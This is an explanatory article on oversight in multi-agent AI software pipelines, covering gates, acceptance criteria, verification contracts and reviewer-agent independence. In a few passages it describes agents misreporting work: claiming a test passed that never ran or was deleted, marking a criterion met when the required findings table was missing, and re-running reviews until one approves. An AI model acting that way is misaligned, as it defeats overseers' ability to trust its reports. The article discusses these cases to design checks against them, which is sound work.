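# Oversight and Review in Multi-Agent AI Development Pipelines

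## What is a gated pipeline of AI agents?

In a gated pipeline of AI agents, several AI systems build something in stages, and the work must pass a check before it moves to the next stage. One agent might write a program's specification, another the plan, and another the code. Other agents, automated tests and people check each output before the next stage uses it. These pipelines usually build software, but they can also produce research or new AI systems. Stages and checks are older than AI, but between 2023 and 2026, language models in some organisations took over most of the writing and then much of the checking.

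An agent here is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. It takes a step, receives the result and picks the next step. Its context is the information the model has at each step, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. Context size is limited, so on a long job the early history drops out unless something outside the model keeps it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) uses the word "harness" for the software around the model, which puts the steps in order, validates outputs and manages failures. When several agents share a job, an orchestrator assigns the tasks and decides which stage runs next. It can be an ordinary program or another agent.

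A stage is one step of the pipeline and ends in a product that somebody can check. A gate is a check between two stages that the work must pass before the next stage can start. The author agent makes the product, and a reviewer agent that had no part in making it judges it. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which waits for checks and approval before it "merges", or joins the rest of the code. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every such change.

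### One change, from specification to release

Suppose a team wants its payment service never to charge a customer twice when a shop's program retries a request. The service may charge the card, but the network may then drop the confirmation. The shop's program cannot determine whether the charge went through, so it sends the request again. A common remedy is to give each purchase a unique key, which the shop's program sends with the original request and every retry. The service stores the result for each key it has handled and returns that result when a key is repeated, without charging the card again.

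A pipeline might carry this change through six stages:

| Stage | Product | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Required behaviour, with acceptance criteria (statements, fixed in advance, of what the product must satisfy) | A specification agent, from a person's request | A reviewer agent and the person who made the request |
| Plan | The steps, files and database changes | A planning agent | A reviewer agent, against the specification |
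| Code | A pull request with the new code and its tests | A coding agent | CI |
| Review | A list of findings, some of them blocking | Reviewer agents | The orchestrator and, for payment code, a person |
| Merge | The shared code with the change included | A merging program | CI, on the combined code |
| Release | A new version in customers' hands | A release program | Automatic monitors and the engineer on duty |

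At the specification gate, the reviewer agent looks for unanswered questions, such as what should happen if a retry carries the same key but a different amount, or how long the service must keep a key. Only the person who asked for the change can answer some of these questions, so this gate is a human checkpoint. The planning agent then chooses where to store the keys, and its reviewer checks whether the plan covers a crash between charging the card and recording the key.

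Once the coding agent has opened its pull request and CI has run the tests, reviewer agents read the change in a fresh context, a new session without the conversation that produced the code, so that they don't start from the coding agent's assumptions. Standards for independent verification call for more separation than this. If a reviewer finds that two copies of a request arriving at the same instant both trigger a charge, that is a blocking finding, a defect serious enough to stop the work. The orchestrator then sends the pull request back and holds the merge. After approval, CI runs again because other changes have been merged since the last run, and the release program gives the new version to a small share of customers first.

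Real pipelines merge some of these stages and split others. The order of the stages matters more than their number, because each stage's output becomes the standard for judging the next stage's output.

### Honest errors and misrepresented work

Review has to catch both honest errors and misrepresented work, which need different checks. The mishandling of simultaneous retries is a typical honest error. The coding agent wrote code that looks up the key and charges the card if it finds nothing, but overlooked that a duplicate request can get through between the look-up and the record. Its summary is accurate but incomplete. A reviewer can find the fault by reading the code carefully or by running a test that sends two requests at once.

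Suppose the coding agent reports that this test passes, but it never ran the test, or it deleted the test after seeing it fail. The code may still be correct, and reading it more closely will not expose the false report. The reviewer needs evidence that does not depend on the author agent's word, such as the log of a test that CI ran independently. The gate can stop the work without establishing whether the agent meant to mislead. A pipeline whose reviewers see only the code and the author agent's summary has very little protection against false reports, even though it has protection against mistakes.

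### Why the gates start early

The usual argument for six gates over a single check just before release, which would be simpler, is that a defect spreads. Suppose the specification had defined a repeated request as one with the same card and the same amount within ten minutes. The planning agent designs a table around that definition, the coding agent writes code to match, and the tests confirm that the code meets the specification. Then a customer buys two identical train tickets a minute apart and is charged for only one. Fixing this means changing the table, the code, the tests and the documentation, and every shop has to change its own program to send a key.

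In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan wrote that early rework costs 10 to 100 times less than rework in the last half of the process. Similar figures became common in software engineering, but the evidence behind them is thin. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found to a 1981 textbook and its related works, and identified only nine sources that used real project data. They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Issues that teams resolved in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than those they resolved soon after introducing them.

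That sample has its own bias, because all 171 teams followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method from the organization that employed two of the researchers. Less orderly teams may fare worse. Still, Menzies and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the result. The original figures date from the era of punch cards, and modern languages and tools make it far easier to change existing code. Coding agents make this easier still, since an agent can rewrite hundreds of lines in minutes.

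So the multiplier is a poor reason for early gates in an agent pipeline. The train-ticket case provides two better ones. First, later gates could not catch the defect because each compared the product with a specification that was itself wrong. Second, the defect affected customers and other companies' programs outside the pipeline, where cheap rewriting does not help.

### Too many changes to read

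Until recently, the main gate in most software teams was a colleague who read the pull request. Some companies now have too many pull requests for colleagues to read them all. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in October that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes per change, reviewing a day's changes would take about 26 people a full eight-hour day at the May rate and more than 300 people at the September rate.

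The September figure of 30,000 looks more like a peak during rapid growth than a monthly average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the chart that accompanied the announcement, which shows about 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, over 10,000 by the middle of August, about 17,000 in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. The chart includes changes of any size in the company's main code repository, so a one-line correction counts the same as a new service. Even the lower figures are far more than a staff of human reviewers could study line by line.

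The separate repository for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is under similar pressure. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says that Claude writes about 90 percent of its code and that manual line-by-line review at this speed is incredibly difficult, if not impossible. The team has moved most of the reading to machines, in layers that run from checks before the pull request to quick reversal after release. Wang also points out that code review used to spread knowledge of the code through the team, and bug counts would not measure the loss of that benefit. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team's position is that nobody now keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A person at a checkpoint may therefore be judging a change to a system they only partly know.

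Anthropic is an extreme case, since few organisations merge anything like 10,000 changes a day, and it sells the tool that produces them. But the same problem arises on a smaller scale wherever agents write changes faster than people can read them.

### From inspections to agent teams

The idea of holding work at a checkpoint until it meets written criteria came to software from hardware. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan recalls moving to software development in 1971 from hardware, where an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the pieces. Software teams had no comparable discipline. They considered a requirements document complete once people had signed it, and people often signed because the deadline had arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of the contents. One of Fagan's first steps was to write measurable exit criteria for every operation in the process. This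 allowed him to define a defect exactly, as an instance in which the product fails the exit criteria of the operation that created it.

Fagan's inspection used about four people with set roles. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, led a designer, a coder and a tester through the material in sessions of at most two hours. They looked for errors and left solutions for later, because Fagan had found that adding even one more objective made a team worse at finding errors. The designer or coder then did the rework, and the moderator confirmed that every issue was resolved. If more than five percent of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. Inspections later acquired entry criteria. NASA's software handbook, for example, makes the author responsible for ensuring that the product meets them before the inspection begins.

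In one trial at the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 82 percent of the known errors, and testing found the rest. Six months of use revealed no more. This was only one small program, however, and the percentage excludes any errors that nobody noticed, which is also a problem for every attempt to measure a reviewer agent on real code.

Robert Cooper worked on managing new products, and he treated the gate as a decision. The term "stage-gate" first appeared in print in 1988, and *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the method as a tool for managers. *The Stage-Gate Model* describes a gate where a project team brings deliverables that the company specified ahead of time, and senior managers judge them against criteria and choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold or recycle. The managers control the money and staff for the next stage, so they can enforce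 a refusal. They also judge whether the product is still worth building, which Fagan's inspections did not cover. In an agent pipeline, reviewers check work for defects against criteria, as Fagan's inspectors did. The orchestrator, like Cooper's managers, needs a short list of outcomes and the power to withhold the next stage.

In 2023 researchers began to assign the roles of a software company to language models. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divided the work into design, coding and testing. For each task within a phase, two agents talked until they agreed on a solution. Only the solution went on to the next phase, which kept old conversation from overloading the agents. Testing included reviewing the code and running the program.

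In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) arranged agents in an assembly line of five roles, from product manager to quality engineer, and had them exchange structured documents instead of chatting. The first versions missed errors during review, so they had the engineer agent write and run tests on its code, with at most three retries. The success rate on MBPP, a set of small Python tasks, rose by 5.4 percentage points. An agent that misread the requirement could still repeat the mistake in its tests.

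By 2026 the field had largely settled on a structure in which a planner divides the task, an executor carries it out and a reviewer checks the result, with an orchestrator managing the flow. This was the most common structure in *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 92 studies of agents in software development, drawn from four research databases. The review also found industrial systems with pass/fail tests at individual stages, which reject errors before they reach later steps. However, only 13 of the 92 studies came from an industrial setting, and the review left out company reports and blog posts, so it is a better guide to what researchers build than to what companies run.

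### Research and AI systems as products

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also used a gated pipeline to produce their review, a small example outside programming. Agents drafted the instructions for each screening task, and the process continued only after a person approved them. Two agents built on different models then judged each publication separately. When they disagreed, they argued for up to three rounds, and if they still disagreed, the paper stayed in. The agents reduced 1,331 records to 127 candidates, which the researchers read themselves, keeping 92.

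The researchers checked 100 of the papers the agents had rejected and found one that should have been kept. From this they estimated that the agents had wrongly rejected about seven papers in all. Because the sample contained only one error, the true number could be several times higher. This kind of check also takes a lot of work, since a person had to judge every sampled paper again.

When the product is an AI system, the specification describes how a model should behave, the code stage includes training runs, and evaluation scores replace the tests used in the payment service. Anthropic reports that Claude already works through research loops autonomously. The pipeline has the same stages in such work, but its gates have less to check against. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues concluded that agents are making progress mainly where someone can verify the output by running it. Of their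 13 industrial studies, five covered testing and quality assurance and none covered requirements analysis, where all seven studies were academic. A compiler will reject broken code, but no comparable tool would have rejected the specification that mistook two train tickets for one.

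## How are acceptance criteria written for a reviewer?

Unlike a compiler, a reviewer agent has no fixed definition of broken code until somebody writes one. If the specification for a payment service contains the acceptance criterion "retries are handled safely", one reviewer could take this to mean that a customer never pays twice, and another that the service doesn't crash when a request repeats. The coding agent may have chosen a third meaning. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) counted subjective criteria like this among the most common blocking findings in their logs of coding-agent work.

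A checkable version might read:

> When several requests carry the same key and the same amount, whether they arrive one after another or simultaneously, the service charges the card at most once and returns the same result to each. If a request reuses a key with a different amount, the service returns an error and charges nothing. The evidence is a CI test that sends pairs of simultaneous requests and counts the charges, and a second test that stops the service after it charges the card but before it records the key, then restarts it and sends the retry.

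A single pair of requests that results in two charges is enough to refute this criterion. The criterion also specifies the evidence needed to check it, so a reviewer who has only the coding agent's summary can tell that something is missing. The team has to set the criterion before the code is written, because a coding agent that overlooked simultaneous requests could otherwise write one that covers only retries that arrive one after another, and meet it without any deception.

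An agent can easily mark a criterion as met when the criterion doesn't name the evidence required. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes an eight-phase method for building software with AI, in which the critique phase must end with a table of findings for each part of the design. In early versions, the agent only had to mark this criterion as met. It did so throughout the projects whose records survived, but the table was almost entirely absent. The gate now checks for the file, and for tests it accepts only a record from a separate process that observed them pass. Moreira notes that the software can confirm that a document exists and is not trivial, but a person still has to judge its quality.

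### The Verification Contract

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a separate document for such criteria, the Verification Contract. A specification states what the system must do, and the contract states what somebody must demonstrate before the system is accepted. An agent can draft it, provided that agent is not on the building side, and a person approves it before any implementation exists. Their illustration is a service that stores documents and takes payments. The entry for one requirement has four parts:

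- **Requirement.** A user can read only the documents they own.
- **Guarantees.** The service returns no document without authentication. For any two different users, no request by one returns a document that belongs to the other, whether through a direct link, a list, a search, paging or an export. The service rejects an expired login token. It never again returns a deleted document.
- **Required evidence.** Tests that generate sequences of requests and check the rules along the way; fuzzing, which means trying large numbers of generated document identifiers; and "mutants", copies of the program with a small fault inserted in the authorization checks, every one of which the tests must detect.
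- **Open question.** May an administrator read all documents?

With the requirement alone, a reviewer would have to guess how far to look. The second guarantee removes most of the guesswork by listing five routes to a document, so a reviewer who has tried only direct links has clearly not finished. The mutants are there to test the tests. If someone deletes an ownership check and every test still passes, the earlier passes were weak evidence that the requirement was met.

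The same illustration includes a requirement that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction, along with a sample report on that requirement. The report marks the requirement as violated and gives the sequence that broke it: a payment request, a timeout, a retry, and two stored transactions. It lists concurrent retries across several running copies of the service as "not verified" because the test environment did not include that situation. The report gives no overall score that could hide either entry.

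*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) makes a similar distinction in contracts for products that are themselves AI agents. A look-up that ran and found nothing has a different status from one that failed, so an agent must not report zero capacity when a database timed out. A reviewer's verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate, and for safety rules an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure. Under these rules, a retry test in the payment pipeline that never started would not count as one that ran without errors.

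Both contracts are proposals. Song offers constructed examples, and Sion and April gave their verifier agents the specification directly in their experiment, without producing any contracts. They also say that deriving such criteria from a specification without inventing requirements is an unsolved problem. An agent that drafts guarantees may add a sensible-sounding rule that nobody asked for, which the coding agent will then have to satisfy.

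### Four gaps between intent and production

How much can a reviewer establish by comparing work with a specification, even a good one? Sion and April answer with a piece of notation. Let R be what the people who commissioned the system need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment in which the system will run, and P the program. Development has succeeded when S and W together imply R, and P satisfies S. The first condition can fail while the second holds. They then divide the distance between intent and production into four gaps, which the payment service can illustrate:

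| Gap | Lies between | Payment example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | The specification treats two identical train tickets as one purchase | A person approves the contract; reviewers report ambiguities |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | Two simultaneous requests both charge the card | Checks against the specification |
| Evaluation | The tests the coding agent can see and the specification | The code passes the visible retry tests and fails on other retries | Keep the reviewer's tests from the coding agent |
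| Model | The assumed environment and production | The tests assume one copy of the service, and production runs ten | Incidents in production lead to new criteria |

Checking a program against the specification can close only the conformance gap. The evaluation gap is the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes hidden tests written from the same specification. The remedy is to keep some tests hidden from the coding agent, because an agent that works until the visible tests pass has no reason to go further. When its program fails a hidden test, the agent receives a counterexample but never the test code.

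The requirement and model gaps are different because they concern whether S and W were the right things to check against. Testing P against S cannot answer that question.

### Closed lists and open instructions

Within the conformance gap, the reviewer needs to know what to look for. Abdo and Brom gave their reviewer agent a closed list of defects for each stage. The list for a specification includes subjective acceptance criteria, technical claims without proof, and earlier decisions that the specification doesn't cover. The list for a set of coding tasks includes tasks that leave a decision to the agent carrying them out, and verification steps that cannot run as written. The reviewer must cite an item on the list for every finding. Abdo and Brom also told it that "no defect found" is a legitimate answer, and the expected one most of the time.

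The reviewer gave that answer in 5 of 111 reports. Nobody checked its findings independently, so the documents may have been that poor, or the reviewer may have been biased toward reporting problems. A closed list limits the kinds of complaint a reviewer can make, but it evidently doesn't limit how many it makes.

A reviewer can instead be told to find whatever is wrong. This can turn up defects that no list anticipated, but it doesn't define what counts as a finding or when to stop. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), agents searched software for security flaws and other agents then tried to refute their findings. About 79 percent of some 171 candidates did not survive. An open search like this seems workable only if a stricter check follows it. Broad criteria also cause trouble in approval decisions. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced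 provenance* (2026), a reviewer agent rejected 40 of 69 defect-free changes, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete, which is true in some respect of almost any set of tests.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) studied a version of this choice with human reviewers in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Teams of three looked for faults in requirements documents. Some reviewers used their own judgement, some used a general checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Members of a team worked through different scenarios. The 48 participants were graduate students, and a later run added 21 professional developers. Scenario readers detected defects at a higher rate than either of the other groups, and they did no worse on defects outside their own scenario. Reviewers with the general checklist did no better than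 those using their own judgement.

Later results were less clear. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) repeated the comparison with the original materials and obtained partly different results. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared scenarios with equally focused checklists, so that only the step-by-step guidance differed. The experiment, with 43 graduate students, found no evidence that the guidance made inspections more effective or efficient, and the students accepted the checklists more readily.

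Together, these experiments suggest that any benefit comes more from narrowing the reviewer's attention than from the procedure. That favours a short list for each stage over one long list for everything. However, the subjects were mostly students reading requirements documents. The main drawback of splitting the work is that it takes more reviewers, which is much less of a problem when the reviewers are agents.

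Moreira tried a comparable division with a language model, using 19 "lenses", each a question aimed at one class of failure, such as what the design assumes without stating it. Across twelve projects, every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, and the average overlap between lenses was 11 percent. But the experiment didn't test the model with only an open instruction, so it can't establish that 19 lenses find more defects than the same effort without them.

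The rules for when to apply a lens worked less well. In the first seven projects, two of the lenses were never used. The governance lens, for example, covered whether the system made every action attributable, but its trigger depended on the organisation, such as whether it had several teams. A system built by one person can also need an audit trail. Moreira had to rewrite the triggers partway through, which suggests that the condition for applying a criterion needs to be written as carefully as the criterion itself.

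### Thresholds and severity levels

A numeric criterion may still depend on judgement, exercised earlier when its weights and thresholds were chosen. In Moreira's method, a project leaves the first phase when its problem description scores at least 90 out of 100 on ten weighted criteria and the person in charge confirms it. Complete use cases and resolved ambiguities are worth 15 points each, so a project that scores zero on either cannot pass. Success criteria are worth 10. Moreira acknowledges that these weights are a matter of judgement, and that changing them would affect the gate far more than moving the threshold by five points. A later rule treats a design as settled when less than 15 percent of its structure changes between versions, and that figure isn't based on data either. Moreira also requires zero critical findings at that point, because a stable design can still be broken.

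Thresholds are more defensible when they are based on counts of events. Song runs each scenario several times and sets separate thresholds for each one. Safety rules must hold in every trial, while quality rules can have a target such as 95 percent. The two are kept separate because an average can hide a serious loss. For example, a new version might raise overall accuracy from 86 to 91 percent but start breaking a compliance rule in 4 percent of cases.

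The number of trials also matters. Suppose the test for the payment service sends 100 pairs of simultaneous requests and finds no double charge. If a fault affects 3 percent of pairs, this test would miss it about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). That makes "no double charge in 100 pairs" a weak criterion for a service that handles millions of payments. The team could require many more pairs or, better, a test that forces the two requests to overlap at the moment when a double charge could occur.

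Severity levels determine which findings stop the work. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service in which several Claude agents read each pull request, defines three levels: "Important" for a bug that the team should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change did not introduce. The service never blocks a merge, so a team that wants a gate has to read the severity counts in its own CI and act on them.

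Reviewers can disagree about how severe a defect is. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 51 defects in the written instructions for a system of agents, reports a kappa of 0.46 for agreement on severity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Severity depended on judgement more than any other part of the classification did. If the line between blocking and minor is that uncertain, the same finding may stop one pull request and not the next. Describing each level by its consequences should help, for example "a customer can be charged twice" instead of "serious".

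### Rule files kept with the code

Many teams store such definitions next to the code, where a change to the rules goes through the same review as any other change. Anthropic's service reads a file called REVIEW.md and inserts its text, as the highest-priority instructions, into every agent that takes part in the review. For the payment service, the file might contain:

```
Important: any path on which one key can lead to two charges;
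  card numbers in logs
Nit at most: naming, comments, suggestions for tidier code
Do not report: anything CI already checks; generated files
Always check: each new payment route has a test that repeats a request
Evidence: every claim about behaviour cites a file and line
Later rounds: no new nits, only Important findings
```

The evidence line helps prevent a common false alarm, in which a reviewer infers what a function does from its name. The last line keeps a one-line fix from going through repeated rounds of style comments. Anthropic also suggests capping the number of nits per review.

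These files tend to grow because every missed bug is a reason to add a rule. The documentation warns that a long file dilutes the most important rules, and advises teams to keep general project information in a separate file, CLAUDE.md. By default, reviewers treat new violations of CLAUDE.md as nits, so a rule that should stop a merge has to go in REVIEW.md or have its severity raised there. Anthropic gives no figures for how well reviewers follow either file.

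### Criteria that make the reviewer measure

A criterion is hardest to satisfy with a mere assurance when the reviewer has to produce the deciding number. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, built an engineering pipeline around this idea. Its agents start from a photograph of a component, infer the dimensions and material, divide the shape into a mesh of small elements, calculate stresses and write a report. The demonstration used a steel L-shaped shelf bracket and passed through four gates:

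| Gate | What the reviewer does | Result for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh review | Counts the features of the part against the photograph, ignoring the modelling agent's own count, and traces the outline for gaps | Pass |
| Convergence | Reruns the critical load case on a coarser mesh and compares the results | Conditional pass: deflection of 10.77 mm against 11.06 mm |
| Analytical bounds | Checks the results against limits worked out from standard formulas | Conditional pass |
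| Design code | Compares each way the part could fail with the limit in the engineering code | Fail: stress of 480 megapascals, 133 allowed |

The convergence gate is a good model for other work. If a calculation is sound, a coarser mesh should give nearly the same answer, and the reviewer can check this by running the calculation on one, without relying on the modelling agent's opinion of its mesh. Similarly, a reviewer of the payment service would send the duplicate requests and count the charges without consulting the coding agent's test report.

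The two deflections differed by 2.7 percent, which exceeded the 2 percent tolerance. Under the written description, a difference above the tolerance leads to rejection, but the reviewing agent called the result marginal and gave a conditional pass, which lets the pipeline continue and leaves a warning for the engineer who signs off. That may well be sound engineering, but a pipeline that allows a verdict between pass and reject needs a rule for when a reviewer may use it.

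### Correct checks against a wrong specification

After the run, Wilke measured the real bracket. Its arms were 150 mm long, where the first agent had inferred 125, and the steel was 3 mm thick, not 2.5. The hole nearest the edge was half as far from it as in the model. Five dimensions fell outside the 15 percent margin the agent had given for its estimates. No gate caught the errors, because the mesh reviewer worked from the same photograph and the formulas used the same wrong lengths. The verdict would have stood anyway, since with the true dimensions the pipeline's own beam formula gives a stress of 400 megapascals, still three times the limit. But a bracket closer to the limit could have wrongly passed or failed.

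The main objection to reviewing against criteria is that a correct check against a wrong specification approves wrong work and leaves a convincing record of tests. More checking of the same sort may not help. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote standard utilities, including make, a program that builds other programs from their source code. The new make passed its agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

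Sion and April respond by having a person read the criteria. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the code is too long to review. It lists ambiguities as open questions, which keeps agents from settling them silently. But someone has to notice an ambiguity before recording it, and no agent in their experiment raised the question about administrators.

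Approval also fails when the approver shares the mistake. In Moreira's method, the AI restates the problem in the language of the field, and the person judges whether the restatement matches what they meant. This can expose a misunderstanding between the two. But if the person's own idea of the problem is wrong, a faithful restatement will pass, and Moreira concedes that nothing in the method would catch the error. An outside expert might catch it. A fluent restatement is also easy to mistake for an understanding of the problem.

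Approvers can probably spot mistakes more easily in concrete cases than in general rules. Song's method derives everyday, borderline, failing and hostile cases from each numbered rule, in language the business owner can read. A shop manager might well approve the rule "the service treats the same card and amount within ten minutes as a repeat", but would be less likely to approve a case that follows from it, such as "a customer buys two identical train tickets a minute apart and receives one".

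Some errors appear only when the software is used. The researchers found the missing functions in make when they tried to build the Linux kernel and other real software with it. Sion and April would turn each discovery into a new guarantee or open question in the contract, so that the next version has to meet it.

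## How independent must a reviewer agent be?

Well-written criteria are of limited use if the reviewer agent has the same blind spots as the coding agent. In the payment service, a reviewer that runs on the same model, or that has read the coding agent's explanation of why retries are safe, may well overlook simultaneous requests too. Developers can separate the two agents in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

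### Four kinds of independence

Engineers first defined the kinds of reviewer independence for human reviewers. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking that a product meets its requirements and serves its users' needs, dates from 1986, and its current edition from August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains the three kinds of independence in IEEE's definition. Technical independence means that reviewers assess the work with their own expertise, apart from the developer. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review and chooses what to examine, how and when. Financial independence keeps the review budget outside the development organisation. NASA funds its own review program centrally, although projects may also pay for services directly.

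Sion and April adapt this scheme to agents by dividing technical independence into independence of context and independence of model. They also replace financial independence with independence of incentive, because an agent has no budget to protect but may have a goal that approving the work would advance.

| Kind | What it requires | How the payment pipeline could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer has not seen the author agent's conversation, reasoning or tests | The reviewer starts from the coding agent's note that retries are covered |
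| Model | The reviewer runs on a different model | Both agents run on a model that tends to forget simultaneous requests |
| Management | The author agent's loop cannot start, configure or stop the reviewer | The coding agent requests new reviews until one approves |
| Incentive | The reviewer's objective does not depend on the author agent's success | The reviewer's instructions reward merged pull requests |

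A pipeline can have one kind of independence without the others. If a coding agent calls a model from another company and gives it a summary of the work, only the reviewer's model is independent. An orchestrator can also make a fresh context less independent by putting its own account of the work into the reviewer's prompt.

Researchers have mostly studied independence of context and model. None of the experiments described below changed who controlled the reviewer or what its objective was, so the case for those two kinds of independence rests on reasoning and on practice with human reviewers. The reasoning is fairly strong for separate control, because an agent that can repeat a review until its work passes will eventually get past any reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes.

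### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

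Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the results with a trusted reference version. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases where eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases with more than one failure.

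About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

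*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models writing in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. This time, many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

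Both experiments were about writing one small program, which is a different task from reviewing someone else's work. But a reviewer has to get the same hard parts of the problem right, so it is reasonable to expect that reviewers will also miss some of the same things.

### How often two reviewers miss the same defect

The cost of shared misses is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability q. Let M₁ equal 1 if one reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and let M₂ do the same for the other. The probability that both miss is the average of the product M₁M₂, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance:

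P(both miss) = q² + Cov(M₁, M₂)

A quantity that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1−q). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together, which here is also q(1−q). Therefore:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1−q)

If each reviewer misses 30 percent of defects (q = 0.3) and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 9 percent of defects get past both. At ρ = 0.4, this rises to 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4 percent. At ρ = 1, it is 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. An independent second reviewer catches 70 percent of the defects the first one missed, but at ρ = 0.4 it catches only 42 percent.

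Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for reviewers with different miss rates:

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1−q₁)q₂(1−q₂))

This version is useful when choosing a second reviewer. Suppose the team replaces one of the two reviewers above with a very different model, which lowers ρ from 0.4 to 0.1 but misses half of all defects. The pair then misses 17.3 percent of defects, almost exactly as before, because the new reviewer's higher miss rate offsets the benefit of the lower ρ.

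### Correlated errors between models

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for current language models, at least on some tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong on about a third of the items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, by the standard formula 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. However, the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the task is very different from code review.

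*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so two strong reviewers may share mistakes.

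This overlap is a particular problem when a reviewer checks a result by working it out again, because reaching the same wrong answer as the author agent looks like confirmation. More recent figures show no less overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

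A majority vote cannot identify the one model that is right when the others are wrong. Code review can often avoid this problem because a single reviewer's finding can stop a merge, and a failing test can then show whether the finding is real. When any reviewer can block a merge, the rate at which all reviewers miss the same defect therefore matters more than the accuracy of the majority. However, any reviewer's false alarm can also block a merge.

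### A fresh context against a different provider

Sion and April compared the benefits of context and model independence in one experiment and registered both hypotheses before the main runs. They used three small Python services. They wrote the documents-and-payments service themselves, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. The services had 46 planted faults in total, each made by one local change to a correct reference program. The visible tests missed these faults, but hidden tests caught them.

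In five runs per service, an author agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the program and tests for it. Reviewer agents in a fresh context then wrote more tests, in up to two phases. In the specification phase, the reviewer saw the specification but not the program, and it finalized its tests before moving on. In the code phase, it could read the program and received up to six mutants that its tests had not caught. A fault counted as detected if at least one valid test failed on it. The detection rates below are averages over the three services.

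| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked by the raw gate |
|---|---|---|
| Author agent | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, specification phase only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 |
| Same model, code phase only | 93.7% | 11 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 |
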